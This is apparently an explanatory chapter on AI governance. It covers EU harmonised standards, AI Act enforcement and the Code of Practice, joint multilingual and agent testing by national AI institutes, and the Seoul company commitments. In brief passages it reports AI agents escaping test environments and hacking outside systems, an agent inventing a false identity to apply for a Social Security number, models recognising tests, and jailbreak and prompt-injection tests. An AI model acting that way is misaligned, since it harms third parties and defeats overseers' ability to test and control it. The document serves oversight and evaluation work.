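Companies in the European Union can usually choose whether to follow a technical standard. Since 1985, EU product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical details to "harmonised" standards. The Commission requests a standard from one or more of three recognised European bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. It checks the finished draft against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that regulators treat it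 as complying with the law unless they can show otherwise. A company that uses another method must itself prove that the method meets the law.

Buyers can also make a standard compulsory in practice. A health ministry might accept bids only from companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Since 1996, American law has required federal agencies to use standards from private standards bodies in their rules and purchases where practical. Purchasing requirements give a government influence only over companies that want its business.

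Courts and insurers apply similar pressure. A judge deciding whether a developer was careless may ask whether it followed the accepted standard, and an insurer may charge more if it did not. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered companies a legal defence that depended partly on following ISO/IEC 42001, an American equivalent or a comparable framework. The pressure is weaker for the worst risks, because no developer could pay for the damage from an epidemic and no insurer would cover all of it.

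Trade law puts pressure on governments to follow international standards. The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade tells members to base their product rules on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety or national security. If another country challenges a rule that follows an international standard, the rule is presumed not to be an unnecessary trade barrier. Peru used the agreement against a European rule that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, and in 2002 the WTO's appeal judges found that the EU should have based its rule on an international food standard. A country with its own AI testing rule might have to explain why it departed from an ISO standard. However, the agreement covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet is probably a service.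 The WTO has also lacked a working appeals body since 2019, so a government that loses a case can stall the ruling by appealing.

A large market can spread a rule abroad on its own. A developer that has to meet European rules to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. But a developer can also delay its European release.

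### The European threshold

The EU has gone furthest in connecting a written specification to binding duties for frontier models. Under the AI Act, a model whose training compute crosses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. A training run of that size would cost about $14 million at the illustrative price used earlier. The provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can contest the presumption, but it must show that the model is less capable than would be expected from its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which helps with small but capable models, and it can change the threshold without a full amendment of the Act.

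Providers of these models must test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can release a model without first getting permission, which the conditional treaty would require. The duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, but PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) notes that providers of models already on the market had two more years to comply.

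### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills part of a gap in the Act, which does not specify how to test a model or how much risk is too much. Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025, just over nine months after work began. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to general-purpose models broadly, while its Safety and Security chapter is for models with systemic risk.

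Under this last chapter, a developer first writes a framework that describes its risk levels, its tests and what it will do if a model reaches a given level. For each model, it must consider four kinds of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model, compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk and adds safeguards where needed. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer must not release the model. Before release, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

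The chapter also generally requires testing by independent outsiders. A developer can skip this if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The chapter suggests that evaluators need at least 20 working days for most tests. These rules resemble the standard for independent testing sketched at the start, but they include no fixed tests or pass mark. The developer chooses the level of risk it will accept, and the AI Office has to decide whether that choice is reasonable.

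Most large Western developers signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the AI Office in some other way that it complies.

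The Code has more legal weight than a promise but less than a harmonised standard. Providers can use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but it carries no presumption of conformity. The Commission could give it "general validity" across the EU by adopting a further legal act. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into possible discrepancies between the Code and the Commission's guidelines. According to Digital Policy Alert, a policy database, the Ombudsman also asked how the Commission was deciding whether to give the Code general validity.

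### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could do little if a provider ignored its duties. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. Another regulation, in force since 10 August, specifies how a provider must give evaluators access to a model and how the Commission chooses outside experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

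The fines are small compared with the sums at stake in an AI race. A developer with annual sales of $50 billion could be fined at most $1.5 billion, or 3% of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. Losing European customers would be a much stronger threat to a company that has many of them.

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their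 training data. Most recipients therefore got questions about copyright and paperwork, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

The harder case concerns AI agents that escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed its own incidents that summer. The AI Office asked both companies for information in October. In early December, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

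Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Act would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bloomberg's sources argued instead that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument would extend the Act further into the laboratory than the official's, because it depends on how the company prepared its tests rather than where the damage happened. The companies could challenge either argument in court.

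The AI Office also has few people for this work. In spring 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced secure channels for whistleblowers. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with providers. Campaigners worry that it will stop there, partly because President Trump has threatened the EU over its fines on American technology companies.

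### Why the European standards are late

The rest of the AI Act was supposed to rely on harmonised standards. The Commission requested them from CEN and CENELEC in 2023 and amended the request in 2025. The two bodies' joint AI committee, JTC 21, was far from finished when the Commission reviewed all its drafts in February 2025. The reviewers found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

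Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist, blames the delays on complexity, limited resources, the need for consensus in one of the largest European standards committees in memory, and requirements that no existing international standard covered. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work by having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts and by agreeing to skip the final vote on any standard that passed its public enquiry. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reported that several committee members feared the changes would undermine consensus and warned of serious unintended consequences.

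The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It specifies a quality management system for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It covers one article of the Act, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". According to Digital Policy Alert, the presumption of conformity came only on 14 October, when the Commission published the standard's reference. This was more than three years after the first request.

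The Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and the opening paragraphs of the amending law on EUR-Lex mention the delayed standards. The Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026. A law that relies on a standard can give the standards body, or companies that slow its work, some power over when the law applies.

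Frontier developers gained little from this delay, because the Commission's request covers high-risk systems and leaves out the systemic-risk duties. Those duties already apply, with the Code in place of a standard. But the Commission has therefore not asked CEN and CENELEC to write a harmonised standard for testing frontier models, and Europe does not have one.

### American, Chinese and industry standards

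In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It describes how organisations can set up oversight and identify, measure and manage a system's risks, but it sets no limits. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI writes guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and helps industry develop voluntary standards. It has released draft practices for automated benchmark tests and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

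The American government also uses this work to compete. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announces a list of testing practices that ten members of the Network agreed on, and in it CAISI promises to keep advocating for American interests. As in the earlier coordination game, the state whose test method is adopted gains more.

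A binding 2025 California law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. The largest of these developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and explain how it takes account of national standards, international standards and industry practice. The law lets each developer decide which ones matter.

China marks its mandatory national standards GB and its recommended ones GB/T. A standard for labelling AI-generated content has been mandatory since September 2025. The standard on basic security for generative AI services is only recommended, but a company must pass a security assessment before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, so it has to take the standard seriously. The standard builds on a 2024 document that requires at least 2,000 test questions. A model must give acceptable answers to 90% of a sample, and refuse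 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. The European Code has no such pass marks, but the Chinese ones mostly concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) discusses loss of control and the misuse of biological and nuclear knowledge, but it is guidance and sets no comparable tests.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing models for biological and cyber abilities and on setting capability thresholds, and its members share information about threats and weaknesses. It can work faster than SC 42 because only a few companies have to agree. However, the same companies write the guidance, apply it and judge whether they have followed it.

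| | Which AI it covers | Main dangers | Tests by outsiders | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Required before release, with exceptions | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| NIST and CAISI | Any AI system; tests focus on advanced models | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical | By agreement with the developer | Voluntary |
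| California's 2025 law | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Developer must disclose its use of them | Binding |
| Chinese security standard | Generative AI services for the public | Mainly harmful or illegal content | Developer may hire outsiders or test itself | Recommended, but supports a required assessment |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members' frontier models | Mainly biological and cyber | Left to members | None |

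Under the American, European and industry documents, developers should check for biological and cyber dangers before release. The documents differ on which models to test, whether an outsider must do the testing and how much weight to give loss of control. None sets a common level of biological or cyber ability at which a developer must stop. A developer can therefore reuse much of its paperwork from one Western scheme in another, but a good result under the Chinese standard provides little information about the risks the European Code covers.

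### The case for standards

Peter Cihon made an early case for using standards in this way in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that international standards bodies already knew how to bring experts from many countries to agreement and spread the results, as they had done with cybersecurity practices that reached nearly 160 countries. Regulators, markets, the WTO and other institutions could then give the standards force, so governments would not need to build a new organisation first. Common standards could also help developers and states trust one another, because each would know what the others meant by a safe practice.

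Rivals can also work on standards without settling their larger disputes. American and Chinese experts sit on the same committees in SC 42, and neither government has to disclose secrets or accept inspectors to agree on a definition. Standards committees can also include many more countries than a negotiation between two powers. At a June 2026 meeting of the group that writes security standards for the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries eligible for World Bank support, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

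Cihon also saw it as a weakness that, in 2019, ISO's work on AI was mainly about making markets more efficient and the leading AI laboratories that worried about safety were largely absent from the committees. The laboratories have since helped shape the Code and founded the Forum, but their most specific work on dangerous capabilities still takes place mostly outside ISO and IEC.

### Objections and replies

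Formal standards are slow to write, and three years is an ordinary schedule at ISO. By the time JTC 21 had finished one standard on quality management, AI agents were breaking out of test environments. Some methods are quicker. The Code took less than a year, and NIST publishes drafts that companies can use before the final version. The number of projects on AI agents in the telecommunication union's security group rose from eight to 25 in a year, though these projects are still far from being standards. Biometric Update also cites advice from the World Bank that governments should not wait for standards to mature. But quicker methods usually give fewer people the chance to object. JTC 21's shortcut was controversial for this reason, and the Code was fast partly because its experts did not need votes from national bodies.

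Industry also strongly influences what the standards require. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, argues that experts from technology companies dominate European work on AI standards, while civil society is outnumbered and short of money. The European Commission replies that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's members in a 2025 survey. This is weak evidence. The Commission holds no official figures and cannot see experts' employers on the committee's platform, and a count of members does not measure who has time to write the drafts. The independent experts might also include consultants who work for industry.

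The Commission's better argument is that companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. The EU also funds groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. The consumer group ANEC gets about €1.37 million a year, though that money covers all kinds of standards. Outsiders can comment on drafts during the public enquiry, and the Commission can refuse to endorse a standard or write its own specifications. But confidentiality rules keep most drafts and minutes private. The European Ombudsman closed an inquiry into this in November 2026 without finding maladministration, but its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness from the standards bodies.

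A deeper problem is that the science of testing frontier models is unsettled. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards requires tests that others can reproduce and that show compliance objectively. Tests of frontier models often fail this requirement because the result can depend on how skilled the attackers are, how long they have and whether the model detects that it is being tested. A poor test may do more harm once it becomes a standard, because a company that passes it gains a legal advantage and has less reason to look for dangers that the test misses.

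One option is to standardise how test results are reported before setting a pass mark. Laboratories could agree to record how many attempts they made, which tools the model had, whether its safeguards were on and how large the margin of error was. Other scientists could then compare results and find out which tests work, even while they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Regulators would have better evidence, but they would still have to decide how to respond to a dangerous result.

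Standards have little influence over what developers do with a model before release, because product law applies mainly to what a company sells. The agents that attacked outside computers in 2026 were still in testing. The EU's Code partly addresses this gap by requiring risk assessment during development, but only for models that the developer intends to put on the European market. California's law goes further by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models and send a summary to the state's emergency office, normally every three months. Neither the law nor any existing international standard specifies how to make that assessment.

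## Joint testing by national AI institutes

No standards body has settled how to test a frontier model, so some governments have tried giving the same tests to the same models and comparing the results. They work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links government testing bodies from ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China is not a member, and Australia and Canada contributed the Network's testing in Mandarin and Cantonese.

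### The change of name

The Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Members agreed on the new name in San Diego, during the AI research conference NeurIPS, and the United Kingdom became coordinator.

Members described the Network's purpose differently. DSIT, the British ministry responsible for AI, said the Network would focus on rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI. NIST added a political aim, saying that American participation should "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That aim makes it hard to include China, although a treaty on frontier AI would require China to trust the test results.

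Observers disagreed about what the change meant. In *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, CADE, a digital policy project, describes a move towards comparable scientific methods and away from "a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treats the American renamings as part of a trend away from safety under President Trump. About a year after renaming its AI institute, NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its consortium of some 280 organisations, although one of the consortium's new groups will still work on chemical and biological security. Finlay (2026), who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, is more positive. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay calls the Network one of the most tangible results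 of the AI summits and wants to link it to the UN scientific panel.

The Network's work has changed less than its name. It held all three of its joint exercises under the old name, and each time the institutes said they were mainly studying how to test models, and only secondarily whether the models were safe.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Mainly Singapore, with graders from other members | Singapore (fraud and data leaks); United Kingdom, EU and Australia (cybersecurity) |
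| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed agents for fraud and leaks; two unnamed open models for cybersecurity |
| Subject | Arithmetic, reading, ability in many languages | Jailbreaks, privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime | Fraud, data leaks, hacking |
| Languages | Up to 14 | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
| Size | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks with 10 attempts each |

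### One model, three scores

In the 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school arithmetic problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9% and the American score was 96.4%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the teams read each other's code and transcripts and traced the gap to how the software picked out the model's final answer and how much text it allowed the model to write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. This cut the measured error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the test.

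The teams' scores differed more on a reading test, though this time nobody had made an error. The American team told the model to reason step by step, refined its instructions and got a score of 82.7. The Singaporean team gave basic instructions with four worked examples and got 77.5. The British team gave basic instructions with no examples and got 73.3.

If a treaty banned the release of any model that scored above 80 on a test of dangerous ability, and the three institutes had got these scores on that test, the American institute would block the model while the other two let it through. Nobody could have predicted this disagreement from the margins of error, which were less than half a point for both the American and British teams, because they do not cover differences in method.

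A developer who wanted to release the model would have good reason to prefer the British instructions, while a rival government would prefer the American ones. The rule would have to specify the instructions or use the highest score any competent evaluator could obtain. Fixed instructions are easier to enforce, but they may lead evaluators to underestimate the abilities of a new model that responds better to different ones.

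### Safeguards in ten languages

A safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. To study this, nine of the ten members (all except the United States) translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two models whose weights anyone can download. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, with gaps of no more than about 10 to 15 percentage points.

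The weakest results were for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. English was sometimes less safe than other languages. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

Some good scores were misleading. One French prompt told a model to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, then asked it to decode a hidden question about the Moon landing. The model mistakenly decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, so its answer counted as acceptable. Translation can also make a prompt a poor test. Canada's Cantonese grader noticed that one request about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was harmless in Canada, where the copyright had expired.

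Human grading is slow, so the institutes also tried using another AI model as a judge. It disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Even a low rate of disagreement can hide a serious failure. The Japanese team examined 400 answers from one model, of which humans had judged 81 unacceptable. The AI judge disagreed with the humans about acceptability in just 10% of the 400 cases, but it caught only 41 of the 81 unacceptable answers. The model's score would have been about 80% with human graders and 90% with the AI judge.

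The AI judge most often went wrong when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. It could also be easy to fool. In one French test, a model that had to keep the password "Delta012" secret replied that it could not reveal the password, but that the password was not "Delta012". The judge ruled that the model had kept the secret, even though the reply contained the password.

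### Agents that commit fraud or leak data

In July 2025 the Network met in Vancouver and published its tests of AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The agents had simulated tools for tasks such as reading files and sending messages. In some tests, the user openly asked for something harmful. In others, the task was harmless, but the agent would encounter a malicious instruction in a file or on a web page. The rest were ordinary requests that a careless agent could handle unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

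The larger agent passed 46% of its tasks on average across languages, and the smaller one 23%. The best result for any agent in any language was about 57%, compared with about 99% for the best categories in the earlier exercise. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison only suggests that safe behaviour is harder for agents than for chatbots.

A pass rate like this reflects both safety and competence. An agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or by using a tool incorrectly, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures. Incompetence could also raise the score. The agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team suspected this was because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

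South Korea's team compared 239 results in English with the results for the same tasks in Korean, and 59 of them, about a quarter, differed. In 50 of those cases, the agent passed in English and failed in Korean. Part of this difference may come from the translated tools, since a tool fails if a translator changes a name in the task but not in the code.

AI judges also did worse here. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports average disagreement with human graders of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. The judges were usually too lenient, but on one set of English tasks about leaking data, an AI judge gave an agent 28% while human graders gave it 84%. Because the judges err in both directions, adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct their scores.

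Some agents also noticed that the tests were artificial. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while advising the user to run such simulations responsibly. More realistic tools might make agents less likely to notice.

### Hacking tests and the number of attempts

The British, Australian and EU institutes tested two models on 119 hacking exercises, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text on a computer system. With the standard instructions, the models solved about 68% and 57% of an easier set, Intercode, and about 11% and 8% of a harder one, Cybench. By 2026, frontier models were finding previously unknown flaws in real operating systems, so these scores are long out of date, but the findings about method are still useful.

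Letting the agents process twice as much text produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on Intercode by 39%. The report identifies this model as E in its detailed analysis but as F in its summary.

The definition of success made a much bigger difference. Each agent attempted every task ten times. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, so its score is 57 percentage points higher if one success in ten counts as solving a task than if all ten attempts must succeed. For model E the difference is 49 points.

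Which definition is right depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants an agent to maintain its software needs to know how often it will succeed on a single try. A regulator who worries about attackers should usually count a single success, because an attacker can often try again. If an agent solves a task on 20% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is

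1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89,

or 89%. A rule that banned models able to complete "half of the tasks" could therefore allow or ban the same model, depending on how many attempts the evaluator gave it and how the evaluator counted them.

The test environment also caused problems. A search of the transcripts found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or unresponsive services, in 40% of model F's failures and 13% of model E's. The instructions for one task named a file that did not exist, and four out of ten attempts failed as a result. Seah and colleagues think a more capable model could have worked around many of these faults. Under a rule that stops dangerous models, such faults would favour the developer by making a model look less capable than it is.

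The institutes concluded from this that evaluators should try different settings on a few tasks before starting, allow enough text that adding more no longer helps, and check that every task can be solved. As of December 2026, this appears to have been the Network's most recent joint exercise. The Network has since concentrated on writing guidance.

### The 2026 guidance

The institutes met in Seoul in July 2026, just after completing their first best-practice document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the institutes wrote it for independent evaluators, whose work it should make easier to compare. The document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, covers tests that software or an AI judge can grade, mostly tests of what a model can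 do.

It tells evaluators to first decide why they are running a test, then define the ability they want to measure and justify their choice of questions. A test of graduate-level science questions, for instance, does not by itself show whether a model could help someone in a laboratory. Evaluators should also check whether the test is so easy that all the leading models do well on it, and whether the answers might have been in a model's training data.

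On comparability, the document recommends that evaluators always grade answers the same way. The instructions and settings used to produce the answers can vary if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, but should stay the same if the aim is to compare how models respond to a particular prompt. By this standard, the different scores on the pilot's reading test could all be legitimate, as long as each institute said what it was trying to measure.

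To find out what a model can do at its best, evaluators adjust the instructions and settings to bring out abilities that the model might not show by default. This is called capability elicitation. Evaluators may tune their instructions to the particular questions in the test and get a score that is too high, so the document recommends dividing the questions into separate groups. Evaluators would use two to five questions to explore, 70% to 80% to improve their methods, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score.

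This works well for a large test but is difficult for a small one. Cybench has 40 tasks, so a final group of 20% to 30% would contain only 8 to 12, and solving one more would raise the score for that group by 8 to 13 percentage points. The document calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

The guidance also recommends that evaluators keep full records, report margins of error and compare AI judges with human graders on a sample of answers. They should state whether the model's safeguards were on, and look for signs that the model cheated or recognised the test. The EU's Code of Practice, cited in a footnote, requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The guidance has no legal force, but it could help a developer or an outside evaluator meet that requirement.

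The document does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or assessments that need a human expert. It also excludes propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person do something. It does not explain how to design a new test or interpret results.

These exclusions cover many of the most important questions about frontier risks. Investigating why an AI agent attacked outside computers would require agent tests and propensity tests. Finding out whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon would require an uplift study, like the randomised trial that Righetti proposes. The document refers readers to other publications on some of these subjects, and the Network plans to work on agents next.

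### From shared methods to decisions

The Network's main achievement is that institutes in several countries now know how to find out why their results differ. They have shared code, graded one another's data and connected their work through two public testing tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. This experience would be valuable under a conditional treaty, in which one country might have to accept another's verdict on a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, cites the Network's study of ten languages, though this does not show that any developer has changed its tests.

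The Network has not agreed on a level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Its joint exercises did not cover biological weapons or loss of control, and its hacking tests had no pass mark. In a separate paper that UK AISI summarises, France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start by asking what decision a test will inform. No such decision depended on the joint exercises. That probably made cooperation easier, because no government risked having its companies' models banned, but it also means the members have not yet had to agree on a result with serious consequences.

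The Network also cannot make a developer hand over a model. The pilot and the language study used models that anyone could download, so the institutes did not need special access. Individual members may have more power under their own laws, as the EU's AI Office does.

Members may also skip the tests themselves. The United States helped to lead the pilot but is not listed as a participant in either later exercise, although the 2025 hacking tests used its version of Cybench.

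## Shared principles and company promises

Most of what governments and companies have agreed about frontier AI is voluntary, including the joint testing of models by the Network's members. Voluntary principles and promises can still change what people do. Shared principles give officials and engineers in different countries common terms. A public promise gives employees, journalists and customers something to hold a company to, and regular reports let outsiders follow its progress. Legislators can later write the promise into law, which is easier when the largest companies say they already do what the law would require.

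Agreeing on vocabulary is a coordination problem, in which everyone benefits from making the same choice, so shared terms spread easily. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is harder to keep because it poses a collaboration problem, in which each developer can gain by breaking its promise while the others keep theirs.

### The OECD principles and the G7 code

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and updated them in 2024. Their topics include human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. One principle is that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm. The principles do not define undue harm or set any tests. China has not adopted them, but in 2019 it endorsed a G20 version that drew on the OECD text.

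The OECD's definition of an AI system has probably had more effect than the principles themselves. It describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention came to use nearly the same words without any enforcement. A company that has worked out whether its product counts as AI under one has therefore mostly answered the question for the other.

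In October 2023, the G7 countries published the Hiroshima code of conduct, which lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. These include testing models before release, publishing their limitations, sharing information about incidents and protecting model weights. Each organisation decides how to carry out the actions.

A reporting framework followed, in which the OECD sends out a questionnaire and publishes the answers but does not audit them. CISAC's *Sommet de Paris 2025 pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a statement on culture and AI from an international federation of authors' societies, overstates what the framework does by describing it as a way to verify how far volunteers comply with the code. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, in 2025. Their reports make it easier to compare what companies say about their procedures, but do not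 show whether anyone followed those procedures.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The United Kingdom held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and the European Union signed its declaration. According to The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation*, the signatories agreed that people should make and use AI safely, that governments should adopt risk-based policies with testing and transparency, and that they would set up a scientific network. A smaller group of governments, without China, also agreed with leading companies that public bodies would help test new models. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes about the same time.

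At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU adopted the main declaration. China is not among the countries listed in Finyear's *IA : création de l'INESIA*. The declaration led to a concrete step in France, where the government cited it when creating INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation. The step was small, because INESIA brought existing public bodies together without forming a new legal entity. In a separate statement at Seoul, 27 countries and the EU promised to work out, before the next summit, the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe.

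They did not deliver these thresholds at the Paris summit in February 2025. The summit's statement, reproduced by the Canadian Prime Minister's Office as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), instead prioritizes wider access to AI, jobs, energy use and avoiding concentrated markets. It also announced a platform for public-interest AI and an observatory on AI's energy use. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed the statement, including China and India.

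The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, while a British spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance. A more specific text might have won over Britain but would have been even less acceptable to the United States. Olson complained in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that the 799-word statement dealt more with economic opportunity than with safety, and that governments should have turned the earlier company promises into requirements.

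The New Delhi summit in February 2026 moved further away from requirements. The technology news site MeriTalk reports that the summit's declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", along with technical solutions and policies that enable innovation, and that this fits the Trump administration's views. Geneva is to host the next summit in June 2027. The summits have attracted more countries since Bletchley, partly by covering subjects on which governments disagree less.

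### What companies promised in Seoul

The most specific promises from any of the summits came from companies. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu. Four others joined later, including Nvidia and two more Chinese firms, MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

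Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their development and use. It would define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it would stay below them. If no safeguards could keep the risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework covering these commitments before the Paris summit.

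A company that kept this last promise would accept a loss, but the text gives it several ways to avoid one. The company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them. It may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. It must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in its assessments, which allows it to involve none.

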